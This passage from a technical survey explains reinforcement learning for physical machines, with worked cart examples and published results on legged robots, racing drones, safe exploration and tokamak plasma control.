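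The actuator network had three hidden layers of 32 units. It predicted a joint's torque from its current speed and position error and from the same readings 0.01 and 0.02 s earlier. The older readings carry information about delays and internal states that no sensor measures. On held-out data, the average error was 0.74 newton metres (Nm), compared with 3.55 Nm for an ideal actuator model, which assumes that any commanded torque is delivered at once. On data from the trained walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 Nm. This is a mild case of distribution shift, since the policies moved the legs in ways that the sine waves had not.

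Hwangbo and colleagues then trained one policy with the actuator network, one with the ideal actuator and one with an analytical model they had tuned for more than a week, keeping the training procedure otherwise the same. The real robot could not take a single step without falling under either of the last two policies. Under the policy trained with the actuator network, it followed random speed commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller on the same robot. (Hwangbo and colleagues put the older controller's error about 95% higher, but these two averages give 62%.) A separate policy ran at 1.5 m/s, beating the robot's previous record of 1.2 m/s, and another got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen poses they tried. The longest walking test lasted only five minutes, without a failure, but the policies stayed in use for more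 than three months while parts of the robot changed.

For racing drones, the main problem is instead that they have to estimate their own position at high speed from blurred images and inertial sensors, and the estimate drifts. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, corrected their simulator with data from the track. They first trained a policy called Swift for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes. They then flew three runs, about 50 seconds in all, in a hall where external cameras recorded the drone's true position.

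Kaufmann and colleagues measured the sensing error by comparing Swift's true position with its onboard estimate, and the physics error by comparing real with simulated accelerations. The sensing error looked random, so they fitted a Gaussian process to it and drew new error sequences from that during training. The physics error was largely repeatable, so for any state the corrected simulator added an error estimated from the five most similar recorded states. Swift trained for another 20 million steps in this simulator before racing.

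Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. In simulations with realistic noise and aerodynamics, an uncorrected policy, a policy trained with randomised physics, and MPC following a precomputed path all failed to complete a lap. Part of Swift's advantage was its access to real data. The alternatives did better when given the same noise model, though only Swift finished reliably. The correction applies only to one drone on one track, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make the vision system fail.

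Some errors have to be corrected repeatedly. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) raced a drone whose flexible camera mount shifted whenever the drone hit something. After a crash, they flew the drone around the track with a slow, reliable policy, then used Bayesian optimisation to adjust the assumed camera angles until the predicted gate outlines matched the images. In simulated tests, this method estimated the angles to within a degree on average.

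Engineers can also make the machine behave more like the simulator. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop on the company's humanoid robot that corrects joint torque at kilohertz rates to compensate for errors in the simulator's model of the actuators.

### Domain randomisation

The random friction and shoves in ANYmal's training are examples of domain randomisation. At the start of each run, the program draws a set of physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, from a distribution $D$ that the engineer has chosen. If $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi_\theta$ on the plant with parameters $\xi$, training solves

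$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;=\; \max_\theta \int J(\theta,\xi)\,D(\xi)\,d\xi.$$

PPO needs no modification for this, because each draw only changes the plant that produces the samples.

A policy that performs well on average over many plants can still fail badly on one of them. Suppose 999 carts in 1,000 can brake at 2 m/s², and one has weak brakes that manage only 1.5 m/s². Each cart approaches a wall at 4 m/s, and the policy only decides how far from the wall to start braking. The policy loses 1 point for each metre of braking distance and 100 points for a crash. Braking 4 m ahead loses 4 points plus an average crash penalty of 0.1, or 4.1 in total. Braking 5.33 m ahead stops every cart but loses 5.33 points. Braking at 4 m therefore gives the better average, but the cart with weak brakes hits the wall at 2 m/s. Because its brakes stay weak, that cart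 crashes on every run, not on one run in a thousand.

Plants outside the sampled range have $D(\xi) = 0$ and contribute nothing to the integral. A policy trained on carts that brake at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² might learn to brake 5.33 m ahead, which is enough for every cart in that range. A cart that manages only 1.2 m/s² needs 6.67 m and hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. The same problem arises with any effect the engineer left off the list of parameters, however wide the ranges are. A policy may still cope with such plants, but the objective doesn't guarantee it. On the MonoRace drone's fastest lap, some measured forces and motor speeds went beyond the 30% band used to test the policy, and the drone kept flying.

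Widening the range has a price, because one policy for all plants can't do better on average than a separate policy tuned to each:

$$\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_\theta J(\theta,\xi)\Big].$$

To stop every cart in the range, a policy that cannot tell them apart must brake early enough for the cart with the weakest brakes. It must start braking 4.2 m ahead if the brakes range from 1.9 to 2.1 m/s², 5.3 m ahead if they range from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², and 8 m ahead if they range from 1 to 3 m/s². A cart with ordinary brakes needs 4 m.

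Flight tests show the same trade-off. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested policies trained with different amounts of randomisation on two sizes of racing drone. Increasing the randomisation helped the policies transfer at first, but too much made the drones slower. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) notes that a very wide randomisation range can also include systems that no policy could control, and that runs on those systems make training noisier.

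A policy can partly avoid this drawback if its inputs let it distinguish between plants. In one 0.1 s step of full braking, a cart with weak brakes loses 0.15 m/s and one with ordinary brakes loses 0.2 m/s. A policy that receives recent speeds and commands can learn to respond to this difference. If the speed sensor is only accurate to 0.1 m/s, one step is not enough to tell the carts apart. Ten steps are enough, but by then the cart has travelled at least 3 m.

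Results with such observation histories are mixed. Hwangbo and colleagues gave their walking policy a short history of joint states. Rudin and colleagues tried several forms of memory and found no improvement in final performance. *One Net to Rule Them All*, a paper on drones, reports that online adaptation did not bring the hoped-for gain and suggests that training time, tuning or the choice of parameters may explain this.

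### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots fall easily. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition that ended in 2015, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and needed human help after 25 of the falls, according to *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025).

Learned policies now handle much harder terrain, but not reliably. *RPL* (2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid back and forth over a 50-metre course with a 20° slope, staircases and stepping stones 25 cm wide with 60 cm gaps. A single misstep ended a trial. The robot completed six of ten trials, three of five with a 2 kg load and three of five without. Two failures happened on the stepping stones, one on the stairs, and one when the load swung.

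The record is better on easier ground. In *ReLoco* (2026), a Tiangong 3.0 humanoid followed random speed commands outdoors for about ten minutes in total without a fall. The researchers also tried to knock the robot over 47 times. It stayed up five times and fell 34 times with the policy still running. The other eight attempts triggered the hardware's protective shutdown, so the policy had no chance to respond.

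*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compares success in simulation and in the real world for two versions of a humanoid policy, one trained with the paper's treatment of terrain edges and one without it.

| Terrain | Full policy, simulated | Full policy, real | Variant, simulated | Variant, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs up | 100% | 10/10 | 100% | 8/10 |
| Stairs down | 99.95% | 10/10 | 99.82% | 6/10 |
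| Deep gap | 100% | 8/10 | 99.94% | 3/10 |

The two policies had nearly the same success rate in simulation, but on the real gap the variant failed seven times out of ten. The problem did show in another simulated measurement, the landing-area score, which reflects how well the foot lands on the surface. At the gap, the score was 0.84 for the full policy and 0.21 for the variant. In the simulator, a foot on the very edge of a step usually held, whereas the real robot slipped.

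Companies publish less detail than academic labs. For example, the robotics company Figure showed ten of its humanoids walking with the same policy, without adjustments for individual robots, and called the results robust. It didn't report how many times the robots fell or how many hours they walked.

### Drone racing in 2025 and 2026

Swift raced in a hall that its developers had fitted with motion-capture cameras for data collection. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) banned such equipment at its first drone championship in April 2025, and each drone had a single forward camera. The MonoRace drone, from Delft University of Technology, won the time trial and a knockout tournament in which it faced three human world champions. Its fastest two-lap time was 16.56 seconds. The organisers' results list no finishing time for either drone in the final.

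The MonoRace policy has three layers of 64 units and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, from the small processor that already runs the flight controls. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions with different balances of speed and reliability. The most reliable completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its mishaps were related to development or hardware. The version that won the time trial completed five of seven flights. It crashed twice because manoeuvres exceeded the accelerometer's 16 g limit, which corrupted the position estimate. Bahnam and colleagues then replaced the bad readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the policy completed all three of its next flights.

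Each version also flew 100 times in simulation with parameters varied by 30%. Average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but crash rates matched less closely. All versions succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, because the simulator lacked the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat the drone of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the event. The same drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds. An Arabic-language report, Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, adds that the score was 4–4 when the autonomous drone hit a gate in the last race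 and couldn't recover. A researcher on the losing team said that the human's advantage was being able to recover after a collision, and that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from other drones could disturb her team's drone. In a race between four autonomous drones the same day, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and one finished.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

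Ben Recht, who teaches control and machine learning at Berkeley, thinks nobody can answer this question in advance. In *Reticulating Splines*, a post on his blog argmin, he argues that training in simulation is an old idea. To solve an optimal control problem by gradient descent, a program simulates the system under the current commands, computes how sensitive the cost is to each command, and adjusts them all. Arthur Bryson published this method in 1962. In Recht's view, reinforcement learning for robots is still optimal control, except that engineers now leave the equations of motion to the simulator instead of writing them down.

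A more detailed model does not necessarily help. Recht cites a paper on autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one. But small errors in a model can still matter, because two systems that behave almost identically without feedback can behave very differently with it. A model has to be accurate in particular respects, and according to Recht it's usually impossible to know beforehand which ones.

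Measurements can't always determine a robot's parameters, because robots normally run with their low-level controllers switched on. For example, under the feedback $u = -0.5x$, the state of the plant $x^+ = ax + bu$ halves at each step both when $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ and when $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$, so recordings of the two plants look the same. If the gain is then raised to 1.3, the first plant follows $x^+ = -0.3x$ and settles, while the second follows $x^+ = -1.1x$ and diverges. Adding a known test signal to the command separates $a$ from $b$, at least where the robot can safely execute it. Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained an actuator network to learn the combined response of the motor and its low-level controller, since the policy didn't need separate models of the two.

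Recht regards domain randomisation as a form of dual control, a method from the 1960s that minimises expected cost over uncertain parameters. This requires a distribution for each parameter, and he asks what the right one would be for friction coefficients. He also points out that a system can look stable when an engineer considers each error separately but be unstable when several occur together. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of how to protect falling humanoids, identified six causes of failure in hardware tests and found that real falls usually combine several, such as sensor drift with a push, or a slipping foot with a control delay. Sampling each parameter independently rarely produces severe combinations of this kind. With five independent, uniformly distributed parameters, all five are in the worst tenth of their ranges in an average of one run out of 100,000.

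One could reply to Recht that policies trained in imperfect simulators still work on real machines. The MonoRace simulator contained no images, yet it predicted real lap times well. Guido de Croon, one of its developers, calls it "stripped-down, pure physics" in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The ANYmal robot walked even though the masses in its simulator could be off by 20%.

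Recht doesn't claim that a simulator must be accurate everywhere, which is the idea this reply argues strongly against. The ANYmal experiment supports his point that accuracy matters in particular places, since errors in the masses did little harm while errors in the actuator model made the robot fall at once. A successful transfer shows that the simulator was good enough for one robot, one task and the conditions of the test. Engineers learn this only by running the robot, as with the variant in *Hiking in the Wild* that seemed ready until it was tested at a real gap.

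In practice, engineers repeatedly run the policy on the machine, find out what went wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator and train again. Recht is sceptical of this patching, which he compares to software development. For Swift, one round was enough on a fixed track, and a second brought negligible improvement. But a robot that works in changing surroundings keeps encountering effects that its simulator lacks.

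## Learning from logged data and on the machine itself

Recordings from the machine capture effects that a simulator lacks, including ones nobody has thought to model. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of these recordings without trying new actions. Training therefore can't damage the machine, but it also can't test whether an action with a high estimated value really works. Learning on the machine provides that test, but it takes robot time, wears the hardware and sometimes damages it.

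### Why Q-learning overrates untried commands

Suppose the cart's logs come from a cautious operator who never accelerated or braked harder than 0.5 m/s², although the motor allows 2 m/s². Q-learning moves its estimates towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x^+, u').$$

The maximum covers every permitted command, so the critic has to put a value on braking at 2 m/s², which appears in no recording.

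A neural network still outputs a value for that command. Suppose that in some state the logs support a value of −10 for coasting, −9 for braking at 0.25 m/s² and −8 for braking at 0.5 m/s². A critic that extrapolates linearly gives −2 for braking at 2 m/s². But the cart carries a load that tips over under such hard braking, so the true value is −30. With $r = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target one step earlier becomes $-1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -2.8$, while the best logged command would have given −8.2. The next update builds on the −2.8, and the error spreads to earlier states.

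The overestimate can occur even without a misleading trend. If ten untried commands are all worth −8, and the critic's errors are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the ten estimates is −4.9 on average, because it belongs to the command with the highest error.

A program that learns on the machine would try the command, the load would tip over, and the program would lower its estimate. An offline program never gets that correction, and more recordings from the same operator don't help. This failure is called extrapolation error, a form of distribution shift.

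### Conservative values and staying close to the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's values for commands outside the logs. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error and minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log \textstyle\sum_{u} e^{Q(x,u)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,u}\big[Q(x,u)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\big[(Q(x,u) - y)^2\big],$$

where the averages run over the logged states and commands. The first term pushes values down, mostly where they are highest, and the second pushes the logged commands back up. If the critic compares only the logged braking at 0.5 m/s² (−8) and the untried braking at 2 m/s² (−2), the untried command receives 99.8% of the downward push. Once its value has fallen to −12, it receives only 2%, and by then the maximum has returned to the logged command.

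Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unlogged command. It fits a state value $V(x)$ to the logged commands by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\Big[\,\big|\kappa - \mathbf{1}\{Q(x,u) < V(x)\}\big|\,\big(Q(x,u) - V(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

and uses $r + \gamma V(x^+)$ as the target. With $\kappa = 0.5$ this is an ordinary average, so three equally common commands worth −10, −9 and −8 give $V = -9$. With $\kappa = 0.9$, underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates, and $V$ rises to −8.27. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best logged command.

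Behaviour regularisation restricts the policy directly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, write it as a return minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the policy's distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that produced the data. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, the best policy is

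$$\hat{\pi}(u \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x)\, e^{A(x,u)/\beta}.$$

If the operator coasted and braked at 0.5 m/s² equally often, and the advantages are −1 for coasting and 1 for braking, then $\beta = 1$ gives a policy that brakes 88% of the time. The operator never braked at 2 m/s², so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero for that action and the new policy never chooses it, whatever the critic's estimate. IQL typically trains its policy with the same exponential weights.

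These methods can still improve on the operator, for example by combining a quick start from one recording with a smooth stop from another. But they can't discover what is missing from the data, and avoiding unfamiliar commands does not always keep the plant safe. If the cart is 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, braking at 0.5 m/s² would take 4 m, so the cart would hit the wall at 1 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in 1 m if it were carrying no load, but the conservative critic gives that command a low value and the regularised policy never selects it.

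### Judging a policy from logs alone

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes offline methods as a lower-risk alternative to learning on the robot. Training offline does carry less risk, but the first run of the finished policy is still an experiment. Engineers would like to predict the policy's return before that run, using logs that a different policy produced, which is called off-policy evaluation.

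Importance sampling, the textbook method, multiplies the return of each recorded run by a weight that compares the new policy $\pi$ with the logging policy $\pi_b$:

$$w = \prod_k \frac{\pi(u_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_b(u_k \mid x_k)}.$$

The plant's transition probabilities cancel, as they do in the policy gradient. The average of $w$ times the return is correct in expectation if the logging policy had some chance of issuing every command that the new policy might issue.

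Because the factors multiply, the effect of small differences between the policies grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose the operator chose between coasting and gentle braking with equal probability at each step, and the new policy brakes 60% of the time. Each factor is then 1.2 or 0.8. Over a 10-second run of 100 steps, the average of $w^2$ is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, so 1,000 recorded runs are roughly as informative as 20 runs of the new policy. If the new policy brakes 80% of the time, the average of $w^2$ is about $2 \times 10^{13}$, and no realistic number of recordings is enough. If the new policy brakes at 2 m/s², the logs contain no runs to reweight.

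Engineers can instead fit a model to the logs and run the new policy in it. This avoids the weights, but errors in the model affect the results. The cart's logs contain no hard braking, and the deceleration they record matches the command, so a model may predict that it also matches at 2 m/s². If the real wheels skid and never deliver more than 1.2 m/s², the model predicts a stop from 4 m/s in 4 m, but the real cart is still moving at 2.5 m/s after that distance. Checking the model against held-out logs would not reveal the error, because they contain no hard braking either. Evaluating the policy with a learned critic has the same weakness.

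### Practising on the robot

A real robot collects data far more slowly than a simulator. After each attempt, a person or a scripted motion has to put the parts back. Repeated contact wears out grippers and workpieces, and a bad command can break them. QT-Opt, an early system, learned grasping from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review of vision-language-action models. At ten seconds each, these would take one robot 67 days.

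Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, cut this to a few hours per task with a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure, which are used to train a classifier that supplies the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the robot attempts the task while the operator watches and can take over with a 3D mouse at any time. An off-policy actor-critic method learns from batches made up half of demonstrations and corrections and half of the robot's recent experience. For tasks with contact, a low-level controller limits how far each command can move the arm's target, so random exploration does less harm.

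The training times below include resets and computation. The comparison policies learned by imitation, usually from the same number of attempts and corrections. Nearly every success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
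| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |

The learned policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. Even after a hundred successes in a hundred trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues didn't vary the conditions widely or test the policies in unstructured surroundings, and they are unsure whether the method extends to much longer tasks.

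Without human demonstrations or corrections, the same algorithm never succeeded on the three tasks that Luo and colleagues examined more closely. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time, and never assembled the dashboard. In training with corrections, the operator intervened often at first and less as the policy improved, until the robot worked alone. Luo and colleagues warn against frequent long interventions that finish the task, because these make the critic overestimate values. This probably happens because the robot's earlier actions get credit for a success that the operator produced.

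Human supervision also works only when the machine moves slowly enough for a person to intervene in time. A cart moving at 4 m/s travels 2 m in the half second a person takes to react. In the Jenga task, the whip moves too fast for a person to correct, so Luo and colleagues supplied 30 demonstrations instead.

### Improving vision-language-action models from deployment

HIL-SERL trains a new policy from scratch for each task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions, so a single model can attempt many tasks. Developers usually train it to imitate people, which limits how well and how fast it can perform those tasks. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning with a method called RECAP, which alternates between collecting data on robots and retraining the model offline.

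In each round, the robots attempt the task, people label every attempt as a success or failure, and operators sometimes step in to correct mistakes. A value network then learns to predict, from the images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. The training program uses these predictions to compute the advantage of each recorded action over the next $N$ steps:

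$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and each step costs 1. If the network expects 60 more steps, and after 10 steps it expects only 40, the advantage is $-10 - 40 + 60 = 10$.

The program labels actions above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative. It then trains the VLA model to reproduce all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. At run time, the robot always receives the label "positive". Bad attempts remain useful because the model learns from them what the negative label means. The value network estimates what past policies achieved and takes no maximum over untried actions, so the cart's extrapolation problem doesn't arise in this form. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function trained on off-policy data could in principle do better, but they found their estimator simple and highly reliable.

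| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Success above 90%; 50% more items per hour |
| Assemble and label boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice as many boxes per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

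A round would have taken about 17 robot-hours for the T-shirts and shorts, 160 for the boxes and 33 for the single T-shirt if every attempt had lasted as long as the evaluation allowed. Box throughput fell after the first round before doubling. On espresso making and on folding a wide range of laundry, the on-robot data more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight. With the same T-shirt data, PPO and a weighted form of imitation improved little, if at all, on the starting policy. RECAP still depends on people to label attempts, correct errors and reset the scene.

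RECAP labels every human correction as positive, which Amin and colleagues call reasonable if experts always give good corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, keeps this rule in its RECAP baseline. *BEE* (2026) challenges the assumption. An operator guiding a plug into a socket may correct its sideways position the same way every time but its height differently on each attempt. BEE trains a second model to predict the correction and its variance along each dimension of the action. It then holds the policy to the correction in each dimension with a weight inversely proportional to the variance. With standard deviations of 1 mm sideways and 5 mm in height, the sideways correction would count 25 times as much as the height correction. On three real tasks and one simulated task, with equal amounts of online data, BEE scored 91.2% on average,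 compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods. It also needed the least human intervention on all three real tasks.

### Growing a verified region by experiment

An operator can stop some bad trials, but supervision alone puts no bound on what the next one will do. Safe exploration methods derive a bound from a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Many use a Gaussian process, which predicts the next state as $\mu_n(x,u)$ after $n$ measurements and gives an uncertainty $\sigma_n(x,u)$ that is small near the data and large elsewhere. The methods assume that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true plant stays within the bounds

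$$|f(x,u) - \mu_n(x,u)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(x,u)$$

for all states and commands.

The cart example shows how this permits experiments. If the engineer trusts only braking up to 0.5 m/s², the cart may travel at no more than 3.2 m/s with 10 m of clear track. To test harder braking, the program can wait until the cart is moving at 1 m/s, 3 m from the wall, and command 0.7 m/s² for one 0.1 s step. Even if the brakes had no effect during that step, the cart would travel only 0.1 m and could then stop in another metre. The measurement tightens the bounds around 0.7 m/s², which may make 0.9 m/s² safe to try next. If such tests eventually confirm that the cart can brake at 2 m/s², the permitted speed with 10 m of clear track doubles to 6.3 m/s.

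Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, turned this idea into an algorithm for neural policies. In their work, safety means staying in a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy always returns the plant to its target without leaving the set. To verify such a region, the program uses a Lyapunov function $v$, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step. It lays a grid over the states and checks at each grid point that

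$$\bar{v}_n(x) < v(x) - Lh.$$

The left side is the highest value of $v$ at the next state that the confidence bounds allow. The margin $Lh$ covers the states between grid points. Here $h$ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and $L$ is a constant that limits how sharply the change in $v$ can vary. If $v$ is 1.00 at a grid point and the bounds allow at most 0.94 after the step, the point passes with $L = 5$ and $h = 0.01$, because 0.94 is below $1.00 - Lh = 0.95$. The verified region is the largest set of the form $v(x) \le c$ in which every grid point passes.

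For its next experiment, the algorithm chooses the command with the widest confidence interval among those whose worst predicted outcome still lies in the region. The current policy drives the plant to the chosen state and serves as the backup. Each measurement narrows the bounds, and the algorithm then updates the policy and verifies the region again.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction, and the first policy was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the region verified as stable had grown considerably and lay within the true stable region. The policy controlled the pendulum much better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

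The theory's value of $\beta_n$, which covers all states at once, made the algorithm very cautious, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 in the experiment. The check then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for the whole region. The grid also limits the method to plants with few state variables, and the full theory assumes that the program can take the plant to any state in the region. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise the algorithm for relying on a manual reset at every time step.

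### Successors without a grid

ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, introduced, judges whole policies instead of grid points. Each run has a safety cost with a budget $d$, and a policy is allowed only if its expected total cost stays within the budget under every model that fits the data:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $\mathcal{Q}_n$ is the set of plausible models. In the first phase, the program runs the allowed policy whose predicted path is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies become allowed, and in the second phase the program looks for the one with the highest reward. Under their assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true expected cost stays within the budget in every run. The guarantee limits the average cost, so individual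 runs can exceed the budget unless $d$ is zero.

With a Gaussian process, ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten runs of exploration on a simulated pendulum and on a simulated cart with a pole. A variant that planned with the average prediction and ignored the uncertainty violated the safety limits. ActSafe's caution reduced its reward somewhat.

As and colleagues also built a version for camera images, which replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Networks with random initial weights provide no useful information about safety, so this version first collects data for 200,000 steps without penalizing violations. After that, it still broke the limits, but much less often than other methods. On a machine that takes 50 commands a second, the first phase would last 67 minutes, during which the machine would need some other protection.

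Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious policy obtained from recorded data or a simulator. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 1 and an accumulated cost of 0.3, an action with an estimated future cost of 0.5 goes ahead, but one with an estimate of 0.8 does not. SOOPER trains its main policy in a learned model, where a run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, so training favours policies that rarely need it. Wendl and colleagues report tests on simulated benchmarks and on hardware.

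### The assumptions behind the guarantee

All these proofs require limits on how sharply the plant can change, and Wendl and colleagues state that theirs assumes the constants are known. In the grid example, the point passed with $L = 5$. If the true constant is 10, $v$ could rise by 0.04 at a state between grid points even though it falls by 0.06 at the grid point. The program would then certify a region that the plant can leave. There may be no useful constant for the jump in force at a contact.

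The uncertainty bounds must also be calibrated, meaning that they contain the plant's true behavior at the stated rate. A Gaussian process can give wrong predictions with narrow bounds if its settings assume a smoother plant than the real one. If the cart's wheels skid above 1.2 m/s² and all the data lie below 1.1, the model may predict 1.3 m/s² with narrow bounds, making a test that leaves too little room to stop appear safe. Engineers can count how often measurements fall outside the bounds, but this checks calibration only under conditions where the plant has already operated.

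The starting policy has to be safe before there are any data to show that it is. As and colleagues consider safe learning unrealistic without some prior knowledge of this kind. If that knowledge comes from a simulator or from logs, the safety guarantee depends on how accurate the simulator is or how complete the logs are. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), a pendulum model with the wrong mass and friction produced a safe region that included unsafe states. The study's algorithm instead started from a much smaller region, with the pendulum within 5 degrees of upright and moving at no more than 10 degrees per second, and used data to extend it.

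The proofs also assume that the plant does not change. When the cart's brakes wear, the old measurements keep the bounds narrow around a deceleration the cart can no longer reach. A program that relies on those measurements would allow a speed at which the cart hits the wall.

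## Learned controllers in fusion devices and industrial plants

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel surrounded by magnetic coils, which keep a plasma away from the walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. It can move within milliseconds, no sensor measures its shape directly, and losing control of it can damage the machine. Training time on a real tokamak is also scarce. According to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022), the Swiss tokamak TCV can sustain a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. Researchers therefore train policies in simulators and run them on the machine without further training.

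### What the controller has to do

The controller adjusts the voltages on a set of coils that position and shape the plasma. Its targets usually include the plasma's current, the position of its centre and the shape of its boundary. In many experiments the boundary crosses itself at an X-point, below or above the main plasma, and from there the magnetic field leads the exhaust to a part of the vessel called the divertor. Physicists call such a plasma diverted, and they call one that rests against a wall limited.

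Stretching a plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes it unstable, so any vertical displacement grows exponentially unless the controller corrects it. In one TCV experiment, the controller acted 10,000 times a second and the growth rate was 1.4 kHz. At that growth rate, an uncorrected displacement grows by 15% between commands and doubles in half a millisecond.

Conventional plasma controllers work in two stages. A program first reconstructs the plasma boundary by finding the solution of the Grad–Shafranov equation that best fits the magnetic measurements. This equation describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic forces on it. Feedback loops, often PID, then turn errors in shape and position into coil commands. This usually works, but engineers must redo much of the design for each new shape. A neural policy can compute the commands directly from the measurements.

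Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, first demonstrated this on TCV. A conventional controller formed the plasma, and at a preset time the policy took over all 19 coils. In the main test, the policy raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and formed an X-point. Between 0.1 and 1.0 s, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the goals of 5 kA and 2 cm. Another policy kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 ms. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably do this too, but with far more design work.

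In the main test, the policy brought the plasma back to its starting condition and lowered the current itself, as planned, instead of returning control to the conventional controller before shutdown. Training runs had ended whenever the simulated machine exceeded certain limits, such as the maximum coil current, so the policy had learned to stay within them, but this training does not enforce the limits on the real machine.

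### From simulator to plasma at DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in San Diego, in a study that *Nuclear Fusion* published in 2026. DIII-D's standard shape controller reconstructs the plasma boundary and commands 18 shaping coils in a loop that runs 4,000 times a second. A separate loop corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second. The policy replaced the shape controller, and the engineers could run it with the vertical loop on or off.

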